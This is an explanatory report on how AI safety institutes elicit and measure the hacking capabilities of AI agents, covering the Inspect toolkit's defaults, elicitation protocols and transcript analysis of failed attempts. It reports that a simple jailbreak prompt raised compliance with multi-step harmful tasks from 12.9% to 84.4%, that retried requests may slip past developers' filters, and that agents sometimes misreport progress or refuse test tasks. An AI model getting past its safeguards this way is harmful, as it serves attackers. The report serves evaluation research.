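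US AISI and UK AISI reported the results for three tasks. In one, the agent had to gain control of a system by exploiting three vulnerabilities. The new Sonnet consistently found two of them, but even with extra hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one, which was the core of the task. In another, it had to get an administrator's login through a flaw in how a website handled cookies. It couldn't write a working exploit even after the tester gave it the right strategy and the skeleton of the code. In the last, it had to redirect victims to a chosen address by corrupting the network's address records. It found every device on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task, but failed to carry it out.

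In these failures, the new Sonnet often had the right idea but couldn't turn it into working code, so a longer task description alone probably wouldn't have helped. A hacker who could write the exploit but needed help finding the vulnerability might have found the model quite useful. But three tasks are very few, and the results depend on how good the tester was at helping. The institutes also reported no probing of the old Sonnet on these tasks, so these tests can't show whether the new one needed less help.

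The testers also had to help the automated agent more than they had planned. After the full run, AISI fixed a Python tool that was timing out and added the target machine's name to the prompt. It also manually gave credit when an ambiguous prompt led an agent to submit the correct flag in the wrong format. The first two fixes raised the scores, which AISI took as a sign that further improvements might be possible. In the software tests, some technical failures may have counted as agent failures.

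Jailbreaking, or getting a model past its refusals, is another way to bring out what an agent can do. The Sonnet report has some evidence on whether jailbreaking also makes the agent less capable. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that each need several tool calls, a simple attack prompt raised the new Sonnet's compliance rate from 12.9% to 84.4% and its average score for carrying out the tasks from 5.8% to 70.6%. When the model complied, it did about as well with the attack as without it.

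This counts against the idea that testers always need a version of the model without safeguards. It may not apply to long hacking runs, because AgentHarm's simulated tools make its tasks easier and a short task gives the model fewer chances to refuse.

### Comparison models in 2026

By July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had used comparison models to measure how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor everyone who runs it, so the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before similar skills are available without safeguards.

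AISI matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 and was five months behind. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models from most of 2025.

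The gap can only take certain values because it depends on when companies released their models. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the short tasks and matched Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, the gap would have grown from four months to nearly seven. A difference of a month or two between these estimates could easily be noise.

Every model had the same budget, with five attempts at each short task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a limit of 100 million tokens for runs on the simulated network. AISI also repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

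For the same number of tokens, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. That might not help if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but given the gains from repeated attempts seen in 2024, it is a considerable advantage.

UK AISI's post doesn't describe the agent. It says AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. By the same reasoning as for the Sonnet tests, this makes the gap between open and closed models look too wide if the closed models had agents that suited them better. In 2024 the institutes tuned their agents for the model whose danger they were judging, so any error would tend to overstate the danger, whereas the likely error here is to overstate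 how much time defenders have. People who download an open model can also train it further on hacking, which AISI's test didn't attempt.

A separate test gives some support to the four-month figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to US AISI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, using different benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes running the model with the settings its developer recommended and reproducing two of the developer's benchmark results to check the set-up. A prompt from Z.ai changed scores on the mathematics tests by 5–10%. CAISI also noted that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

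AISI and CAISI then worked together on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before its weights were due to be made public. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

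On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two US models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models.

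The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the US models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. This made the comparison fairer than one using the public versions. The institutes reported a standard limit of 100 million tokens for the simulated network, but they didn't report a budget for ExploitBench or describe the agent used in either test. They also didn't name the leading US models in the text, which makes the comparison harder to repeat than the ones from 2024.

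GLM-5.2's score is a reason to be slightly cautious about how exact these numbers are. CAISI had given it 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier in July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment gave it 24%. The difference is rather large for chance, so the test or the scoring may have changed. It is still small compared with the gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models.

Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on it and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to run Kimi K3 through the same tests as the other open models once the weights were public, but AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 has no such follow-up.

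## The Inspect toolkit and its default agent

In 2024 the institutes adjusted their agent between tests, which made the scores harder to compare. AISI's Inspect toolkit comes with a ready-made agent that testers can use for every model. Several other evaluators have adopted the toolkit, so their work is easier to compare with AISI's. But a flaw in the toolkit can distort the scores of everyone who uses it.

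### How Inspect puts a test together

A test in Inspect begins with a dataset, which is a table of tasks. Each row has an input, such as the description of a hacking challenge, and a target, such as the flag. A solver turns the input into an answer, and a scorer compares the answer with the target. The simplest solver in AISI's documentation sends the input to the model and collects the reply. A solver can also be an agent that works for hundreds of steps.

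For an agent, the tester also chooses the tools and the sandbox. AISI's guide shows a capture-the-flag test written in one short file. The test uses the built-in agent, two sentences of instructions, a command line, a to-do list, a Docker container as the sandbox, and a scorer that looks for the flag in the answer. To test a different model, the tester changes only the model's name.

AISI classifies sandboxes by which tools they allow, how well they protect the host computer and how much network access they give. These are safety decisions, but they also affect scores. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't download a program that a human hacker would use.

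Inspect records the messages, tool calls and scores from each run in a log. If the scorer is wrong, the tester can fix it and rescore the log without repeating the run. A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities.

### What the default agent does

Inspect's built-in agent, react(), is a ReAct loop. AISI's documentation for it, *ReAct Agent*, recommends it as the baseline for judging more complicated agents and warns that it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that outperforms it across a varied set of tasks.

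The default prompt, as documented at the end of May 2026, tells the model that it is a helpful assistant trying to submit the best possible answer. It also tells the model to do some reasoning before each action and to call a tool named "submit" when it has finished. Testers add their own instructions about the task. The default prompt doesn't tell the model to check its work or to try another approach after a failure, two things agents often failed to do in AISI's May 2024 tests. Newer models may do both without being told.

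Models sometimes write that they are about to run a command and then don't run it. Some ReAct agents end the run when this happens. The Inspect agent instead sends the model a message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, or to call the submit tool if it has finished. AISI's 2025 documentation, *Agent Protocol*, describes much the same behaviour, so this default has lasted.

By default, the agent gets one submission, as it did in 2025. Testers can allow more with a setting called "attempts". These are repeated submissions within one run, unlike the ten attempts behind a pass@10 score, which each start afresh. After a wrong submission, the agent is told so and continues with everything it has learned so far. This is known as oracle feedback. AISI's own capture-the-flag examples allow three attempts, so a beginner who copies one runs a more generous test than the default.

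The agent has no token or time limit of its own, and testers set these limits for the whole test. According to AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since July they have also been able to count only the tokens that the model writes, or to weight different kinds of token differently. A limit on written tokens doesn't count the tokens that the model rereads.

The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a less obvious limit. When the record of a run outgrows the window, the default agent stops, even if most of its token budget is left. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record, perhaps because the commands produce long output. A window of 200,000 tokens is then full after 40 steps. By then the agent has used about 4 million tokens, counting each time it rereads the record. If the tester had set a budget of 10 million tokens, the agent would stop after using only about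 40% of it.

To avoid this, testers can turn on compaction, which shortens the earlier part of the record so that the agent can continue. Inspect can delete old tool results, ask the model for a summary, or use a method supplied by the model's developer. Once compaction is on, it starts by default when the window is 90% full, according to AISI's *Compaction*. The log still keeps the whole record. In February 2026 AISI added an automatic option, which tries the developer's method first and falls back on a summary. AISI recommends this option, but react() still leaves compaction off by default, according to the current reference page, *inspect_ai.agent*.

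Since 28 February 2026, the agent has also stopped if the model refuses three times without submitting an answer. By default, react() doesn't retry blocked requests. Testers can have Inspect retry them, and a request near the borderline of a developer's filter may then get through.

### Different settings under the same name

In April 2026 AISI added a second built-in agent, deepagent(), for long tasks. According to AISI's *Deep Agent*, the agent can hand parts of the work to subagents with their own context windows, keep notes that survive compaction, and maintain a plan. Its prompt also includes instructions for the model to diagnose failures and verify results. The agent retries blocked requests up to three times.

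AISI's researchers sometimes change the defaults too. For the main experiment in their June 2026 study of computing budgets, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models in the same ReAct agent, built in Inspect, but turned on compaction and allowed almost unlimited submissions.

| | react() default | deepagent() default | McFadyen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions per run | 1 | 1 | Up to 999 |
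| As the context window fills | Run ends | Automatic compaction | Summary at 130,000 tokens |
| Notes, plan and subagents | No | Yes | No |

A paper that describes its agent only as "Inspect's ReAct agent" therefore leaves out a lot. The version also matters, because AISI released about 120 versions of Inspect between late January and the end of October 2026. On 30 May, it changed the agents' prompts to encourage models to make several independent tool calls at once. On 16 September, it made compaction summaries more detailed and stopped automatically giving some tools administrator rights. The same model could do worse after that update on tasks that need those rights.

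### Who uses it, and why

US AISI used agents built in Inspect for its Cybench tests in 2024. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. Other governments' institutes have also adopted the toolkit.

METR built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023. It moved its main measurements to Inspect in January 2026, and METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects. METR has since built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect. METR and Apollo do not necessarily use AISI's default agent, since a team can write its own agent and still use Inspect for the sandbox, logs and connections to models.

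Apollo said that Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. Another team can install the same version, rerun a test and check whether the result is the same. If every model runs in the same agent, a difference in scores is less likely to come from one model having had better tools, though the agent may still suit some models better than others.

Shared code also gets more scrutiny. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and its changelog lists hundreds of fixes. A small team with a private agent would have to find such bugs alone and would probably miss some.

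Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also lists the drawbacks Apollo expected. It would have less control over basic design decisions, general-purpose software might be more complicated than it needed, and new features could take longer to arrive. These drawbacks affect Apollo's own engineers, while the drawback for people who read the results depends on how much the choice of agent affects scores.

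### What happens when only the set-up changes

METR's move let it measure this. METR (2026) compared the "time horizons" of five models on the same set of tasks under both platforms. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
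| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The uncertainty is large. For Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect, the 95% range runs from 71 to 437 minutes. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. It took this as reasonable evidence that Vivaria's scaffold had slightly improved their performance. If the platform made no difference, two or more significant results out of five would occur only about 2% of the time, assuming the five tests are independent.

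The effect may not be stable, though. METR also ran three of the models on a newer, larger set of tasks, where o3 did slightly better in Inspect, at 119 minutes against 116. The scaffold and its prompts changed along with the platform, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

Even modest changes can affect how far apart two models look. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's in Inspect, though some of that difference is noise, given such wide ranges.

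AISI's documentation points to smaller effects. On Cybench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, AISI saw no difference in performance between react(), deepagent() and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This fits its earlier finding that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds on software problems had shrunk since late 2024. However, the documentation gives no scores, so readers can't tell how small a difference AISI could have detected.

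It also says that react() can do worse on long tasks, because it loses track of earlier work and doesn't reliably break the job into parts. AISI gives no measurements for this. The evidence that scaffolds hardly matter is therefore weakest for long tasks such as network attacks, where underestimating an agent's capabilities would be most serious.

### Two evaluators with one blind spot

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a new model can break into a certain kind of network. Suppose also that a model with this ability has a one-in-five chance of failing when tested with any one agent, and that a model without it always fails.

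The model could fail the test because it lacks the ability, which has a probability of 0.5, or because the agent prevented it from showing an ability it has, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it fails, the chance that it has the ability is therefore 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%.

Suppose a second evaluator tests the model and it fails again. If the second team used a different agent with unrelated flaws, the probability that the model is dangerous and both agents missed the ability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. If both teams used the same agent, the same flaw would affect both tests, and the chance stays at 17%. In that case, officials who see two institutes agree may be far more reassured than they should be.

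The second team would still help, because it might catch a broken sandbox or an unlucky run. The problem also arises mostly when the model fails, because if the model does break in, it doesn't matter much whose agent it used.

Inspect's changelog has examples of shared faults. Until 23 May 2026, Inspect's general setting for how hard a model should reason had no effect on Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5 or on Gemini 2.5, and users got no warning. Two evaluators who asked for high effort would both have tested the model without it. McFadyen and colleagues tested Claude models from that period, but they also set a reasoning budget in tokens, so the fault probably didn't affect their results.

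In October AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that made compaction start too early with OpenAI's reasoning models. Inspect was counting some of their reasoning twice, possibly because of a change in May that was meant to add reasoning missing from OpenAI's own counts. If so, for about five months these agents were replacing their detailed records with summaries sooner than they needed to.

Shared faults can also raise scores. Until 16 May, an Inspect scorer for numerical answers could accept 25 when the right answer was 5. The changelog doesn't include how any of these faults affected published results, and some of the effects may have been tiny.

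The case against shared defaults still rests on reasoning and examples like these. METR's comparison measured how much scores changed when one evaluator switched platforms, not how often several evaluators make the same mistake. Researchers could measure that by running the same models in several agents on the same tasks and counting the tasks that another agent solves but the default agent never does. If such tasks are rare, the shared default does little harm.

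### Using other agents

The easiest remedy is to change only the agent. Inspect lets testers replace react() with deepagent() or their own loop. A person can also attempt the task in the same sandbox, which helps show whether it can be done with the tools provided.

Testers can also use the coding agents that AI companies sell. The company that trained a model has probably worked far longer on fitting an agent to it than an outside tester could. Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, maintains software for running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and others inside Inspect. A "bridge" intercepts each request the agent would have sent to a model's developer and passes it through Inspect, so that Inspect can record it and apply the test's limits.

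These agents need some adjustment before testing. In April, Meridian Labs (2026) raised a time limit on Codex CLI's requests from five minutes to an hour. In May, it turned off the usage data that Codex CLI and Gemini CLI send back by default, which matters to a body like AISI that doesn't want companies to learn the details of its tests.

Since June, the bridge has also ignored the agent's own settings for things like reasoning effort and reply length, and used the tester's instead. This makes models easier to compare, but it removes part of the tuning that was the reason to use the company's agent. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may prefer to turn the agent's settings back on.

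Two different agents inside Inspect still share the code that connects to models, and often the scorer. In the earlier example, suppose that half of each agent's one-in-five chance of missing the ability comes from this shared code. Both agents will then miss it about 11% of the time, and after both fail, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%, compared with 17% after a single agent fails and 4% after two unrelated agents fail. If officials will rely on a result as reassurance, it would be worth rerunning some of the failed tasks outside Inspect.

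AISI has meanwhile been sharing more of its set-up. On 18 June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems behind its tests, with code where AISI has made it public. The guide covers five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluate | The framework for writing and running tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes matched to the risk of the work |
| Connect | A system between researchers and model providers that records calls and controls costs |
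| Run | The machines, data and computing power that researchers work with |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for running the largest open-weight models |

AISI hopes that other organisations will use the Playbook to build "their own AISI". This could save a new institute a great deal of work. Most of what it would copy, such as cost controls and data storage, has little to do with how well an agent performs, so an institute with a small budget could reasonably copy those parts and put its own effort into a different agent.

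## The 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments

After changing an agent, even by adding one line to its prompt, testers have to find out whether the change helped. In 2025, AISI described this work as part science and part craft. Methods were often inconsistent, and what worked with one model or task often failed with another, so testers found it hard to build on earlier results. The Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how AISI's teams run these experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* then set out the approach, along with a checklist of best practices. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page dates the post to 16 July 2025.

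### What the checklist covers

Much of the checklist is ordinary experimental method. A team needs a baseline, which is the agent's score without the change being tested. The choice of baseline matters because almost any change looks like an improvement over a broken agent.

The team also has to choose a type of analysis before it sees the results, because otherwise it could report whichever score looks better. For example, a prompt might make an agent more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, which would raise its pass@1 but hardly affect its pass@10. AISI also recommends a pilot study, a small first run that shows whether the experiment works and how much the scores vary.

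Testers keep practice tasks apart from test tasks to prevent data leakage. Even reading a failed attempt at a test task and adding a helpful hint to the prompt can cause leakage. Distribution shift occurs when the practice tasks differ in kind from the test tasks. If a team tunes a prompt on website attacks and then tests it mostly on cryptography, the prompt may look useless because it is specialised for website attacks.

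*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a more specific rule and refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for the details. The Network, whose ten members include the UK and the US, recommends splitting the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Testers explore two to five tasks by hand, use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and keep 20–30% for the final score. The document mainly covers tests simpler than agent tests, but the Network expects much of its advice to apply to agents too.

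Inside AISI, researchers report their results in a common format, including failures. This saves colleagues from repeating experiments that didn't work. It also matters because a useless technique will look helpful in a few experiments by luck, and colleagues who heard only about those would adopt it.

The rest of the checklist covers how to build a good agent. It says testers should find and fix egregious failures, such as o1's garbled tool calls in 2024, and make sure the agent has suitable tools. AISI also advises them to try every prompting technique that might help, including asking the model to reason step by step, though this probably helps less than it used to because many newer models do it without being asked. The checklist also gives guidance on scaffold design, though AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them.

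AISI's list of techniques leaves out fine-tuning, although AISI named extra training as one of its methods in October 2024. This may be partly because AISI often lacks the access it needs to fine-tune the models it tests. The Network's advice concentrates on prompts and settings and doesn't cover fine-tuning either.

### An example with 40 tasks

In an invented example, a team has 40 hacking tasks and wants to know whether its agent does better when prompted to write a plan first. The baseline is the same agent with the same model, tools and token budget, but without that instruction. The team decides in advance to compare the average success rate per attempt, task by task.

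The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls its percentages a rule of thumb. They would give the team about four tasks to explore, 28 for tuning and eight for the final test. Because eight is very few, the team instead explores four tasks, tunes on 12 and holds back 24. It spreads each kind of task across the sets to limit distribution shift.

The team reads the transcripts from the four exploratory tasks and finds that the agent sometimes puts its plan inside a tool call, which then fails. After fixing this, the team runs a pilot on the 12 tuning tasks, with five attempts per task for the baseline and for each of five wordings of the instruction, for a total of 360 attempts.

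The team keeps the wording that scores best, but it can't use that score to judge how much planning helps. Even if none of the five wordings helped, the best one would beat the baseline by about five percentage points on average, given the amount of luck assumed below. The team therefore needs to measure the benefit on tasks it hasn't used.

The pilot also helps the team decide how many attempts to make in the final test. The measured improvement is uncertain for two reasons: the instruction really does help more on some tasks than on others, and the agent's luck varies between attempts. Let a be the variance of the real effect between tasks, and b the variance due to luck when the team makes one attempt with each prompt. With T tasks and n attempts per task with each prompt:

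standard error of the average difference = √((a + b/n) / T)

Say that the pilot gives rough values of 0.0225 for a and 0.24 for b. The standard errors are then:

| Attempts per task with each prompt | 24 test tasks | 8 test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5 points | 18.1 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Unlimited | 3.1 points | 5.3 points |

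Extra attempts help a lot at first and then very little, because they can't remove the differences between tasks. The team chooses ten, the usual number in AISI's Trends Report, for a total of 480 attempts. If planning really adds ten points, this test has slightly under a 60% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. With eight test tasks, the chance would be about 20%.

In the final test, the agent succeeds in 96 of 240 attempts (40%) without the instruction and 120 of 240 (50%) with it. The instruction helps on 11 tasks, hurts on three and makes no difference on ten.

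For the error bars in its Trends Report, AISI divided the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The team does the same with its 24 differences, which have a standard deviation of 21 points. The standard error is therefore 21/√24, or 4.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points.

The team would have missed this if it had treated the two averages as coming from unrelated sets of tasks. Suppose the success rates with each prompt have a standard deviation of 37 points, since some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. The standard error of the difference would then be √2 × 37/√24, or 10.7 points, and a ten-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Comparing the prompts task by task avoids this problem because a hard task is usually hard with either prompt.

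So planning probably helps, but perhaps by very little. A team testing for dangerous capabilities should use the instruction anyway, since a useless prompt would probably do little harm. It might also try both prompts on every task, because planning hurt performance on three of them. A fair baseline for using both prompts would be 20 attempts with the old prompt rather than ten.

If the interval were −4 to 12 points, the team should record that it couldn't tell whether planning helped. Writing "planning doesn't help" would discourage colleagues from trying an idea that might raise scores by several points.

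### Five to twenty times more training

AISI claimed that elicitation can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training, but cited only "research". The numbers match estimates in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which are based on other researchers' published results rather than new experiments.

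To calculate their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, they add a technique to a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its new score. They then estimate how much compute, C′, it would have taken to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model that had used about seven times as much compute.

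Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. AISI reports this as "between five and twenty times", but both numbers are minimums. The gains depended heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute on following instructions, but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that matching five times the training compute on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as the extra training, which tends to help with nearly everything.

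Most of the techniques also involved fine-tuning either the model itself or a second model that checked its answers. Of the 16 in the paper's summary table, only three had an estimated gain and needed no extra training. Showing the model a few solved examples improved its performance on one benchmark as much as using more than 26 times the training compute, and less on others. Asking it to think step by step was equivalent to using more than nine times the training compute on many benchmarks. An agent called LATS was equivalent to using more than ten times the training compute on a coding test, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. These three results are closer to what AISI means by elicitation, but they are weak evidence for a general claim.

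The results also come from models released by 2023, which had little of the reasoning and tool use that developers now train into their models, so they are weak evidence of how much the same techniques would add today. A more recent estimate of a related trade-off, from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, is that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more compute when it runs to get the same performance. That rate also varies between tasks.

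### What AISI measured on software tasks

AISI has better evidence from the comparison of scaffolds in its Trends Report of December 2025, though it comes from a single benchmark, SWE-bench. AISI reported a gain of almost 40% for late 2024, but it isn't clear whether that means percentage points or a percentage of the simple agent's score. Either would be a big improvement. If the simple agent solved 40% of the problems, the better one would solve nearly 80% on the first reading and nearly 56% on the second.

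The difference was large compared with progress in the models. According to AISI, the newest and strongest model in a simple agent had historically performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

Outside developers could see the SWE-bench problems and were competing on a public ranking, so some of the gain may have come from fitting scaffolds to the benchmark. Luck will also have raised the top agent's score somewhat, as it did for the best of the five prompts in the example. We can't tell from AISI's comparison how much a new scaffold would add on private tasks.

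The gap has since narrowed, but newer models don't necessarily need less help from a scaffold. SWE-bench might have become too easy, or, as AISI suggested, developers might not yet have had time to build scaffolds that suit the newest models. To tell these explanations apart, AISI could run old and new models in both kinds of agent on harder tasks, and repeat the test a few months later.

### Elicitation as a model of attackers

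AISI proposed two further uses for elicitation experiments, one of which is to estimate what different kinds of attacker could do with a model. Attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their computing power and their knowledge of the subject. Subject knowledge affects both the prompts they write and how well they can judge the answers.

A tester could run the same tasks several times with increasing effort. A plain prompt and a few attempts might represent a beginner, while a custom scaffold, expert advice and a large budget might represent a well-funded team. If the model succeeds only with the second set-up, the immediate danger comes mainly from skilled groups, which a single score at maximum effort would not show.

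The idea is reasonable, but AISI gave no evidence of how much elicitation each kind of attacker does. Its skill levels for hacking tasks, which by 2025 went up to people with at least ten years' experience, measure how hard a task is, not how much work has gone into the agent. AISI came closer to measuring that work with the hints it gave the agent in the 2024 Sonnet tests, but it published only three examples of them.

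The levels may also not stay separate for long, because one skilled person can build a good scaffold and share it with beginners. Davidson and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that many more people could improve a model than could train one, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Computing power is harder to give away, so it probably separates attackers more reliably than know-how does.

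### Elicitation as a forecast

The other use is forecasting. If careful elicitation gets today's model to do something it can't normally do, a later model may be able to do it without help. AISI thinks this could be a way to predict future capabilities with few resources.

Such a forecast might use the compute-equivalent gain. AISI's Trends Report cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a technique that improves a model as much as five times the training compute would give about a year's warning, and one equivalent to 20 times the compute would give about two years'. Better training methods would shorten the warning, and for the reasons above, a gain measured on one test may not apply to another.

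The SWE-bench results count against the simplest version of the idea, which is that the next model, without a special scaffold, will match the current best agent. New models kept falling short of the previous generation's best agent. The forecast might still have been right about a model two generations later. AISI didn't publish a test of this, but it could use old data to check how long later models took to reach the best elicited scores from 2024 in a simple agent.

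Another forecast is how much more people will get out of the same model after its release. AISI had already said in October 2024 that new agent frameworks and elicitation methods could be a reason to test a model again. Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a "safety buffer" for later improvements by starting protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Nobody knows how big the buffer should be. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the use of evaluations in regulation, argues that developers often can't yet justify the assumption that they have elicited a model's abilities adequately, or the assumptions behind forecasts of future models.

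### When to stop

The protocol gives AISI's researchers a shared standard for running experiments and reporting them to one another. It is a guide to good practice, and AISI did not promise to publish the experiments or to spend a minimum amount of effort on each model.

The advice to exhaust prompting techniques also sets no stopping point, because someone can always think of another prompt. A team could stop when its last few ideas haven't improved results on the tuning tasks. This rule is practical, but the lack of improvement may only mean that the team has run out of good ideas.

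In 2026 AISI released optstop, software for a narrower stopping problem. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the tool, which stops repeating a test once the score estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requests more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since one rare success may be what matters. In trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% without affecting the estimated scores. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the statistics behind it.

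In the example above, a tool like this might have made many of the 480 attempts in the final test unnecessary. It couldn't have shown whether a sixth wording would have beaten the other five, because an agent's score can be very precise even when the agent is poor.

The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Such a record would be useful to outsiders reading an AISI score, since a score reached after trying two prompts reflects far less effort than one reached after trying 200. AISI could publish the number of set-ups each team tried, and how much the last few improved the score, without revealing anything about the tasks.

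## Reading transcripts to find what went wrong

A failed attempt scores zero whether the model lacked the skill, a tool broke, the model refused, or the agent gave up early or ran out of tokens. Testers who want to improve the agent need to know the cause, because changing the prompt won't fix a broken network connection. Officials need to know it too, because a failure is reassuring only if the model lacked the skill. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, adds that two agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport their progress or do something disruptive.

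Failures that don't come from a lack of skill fall roughly into three groups:

| Cause | Typical signs in the transcript | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | "Command not found", timeouts, a target machine that never answers | Repair the tool or sandbox |
| Refusal | Apologies, warnings from the developer's filter | Get a version without safeguards, or work round them |
| Weak agent design | Loops, missing tool calls, early surrender | Change the prompts, tools or scaffold |

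The groups overlap. If an agent writes that the files it needs are missing, it may be giving up too easily, or the testers may have forgotten to put the files in the sandbox. Somebody has to look there to find out.

### What AISI found in 6,390 attempts

UK AISI posted the full version of the October study on a research forum. It covers nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, which AISI called A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks, in a plain ReAct agent with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

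AISI first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd. It then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts and searched for stock phrases. Finally, it had another model, GPT-4.1, read messages one at a time and mark whether each contained a given statement, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. These scans covered only ten unsolved and ten solved tasks. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30.

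B4 had the worst fault. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags. AISI had set no limit on submissions, so each refusal counted as a wrong answer and the attempt continued. B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Inspect allows only one submission by default, so under that setting the first refusal entered into the tool would have ended the attempt. AISI had already noticed B4's refusals when reading failed attempts by hand, and the unusual transcript lengths then showed how common they were.

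B5 refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a usage-policy warning. It solved 55% of the tasks despite this, so it may have been capable of more. AISI's shorter post gives B5's 10% as its example of refusals and leaves out B4's 30%.

Older models were more likely to give up. In 20–60% of their messages on the unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. B2 ended one attempt by thanking the user and saying goodbye. A1 wrote a message addressed to "My dearest friend", saying it had no access to the program files. For A1, B2 and B3, long messages became more common as an attempt went on, and tended to appear where the agent had stopped calling tools.

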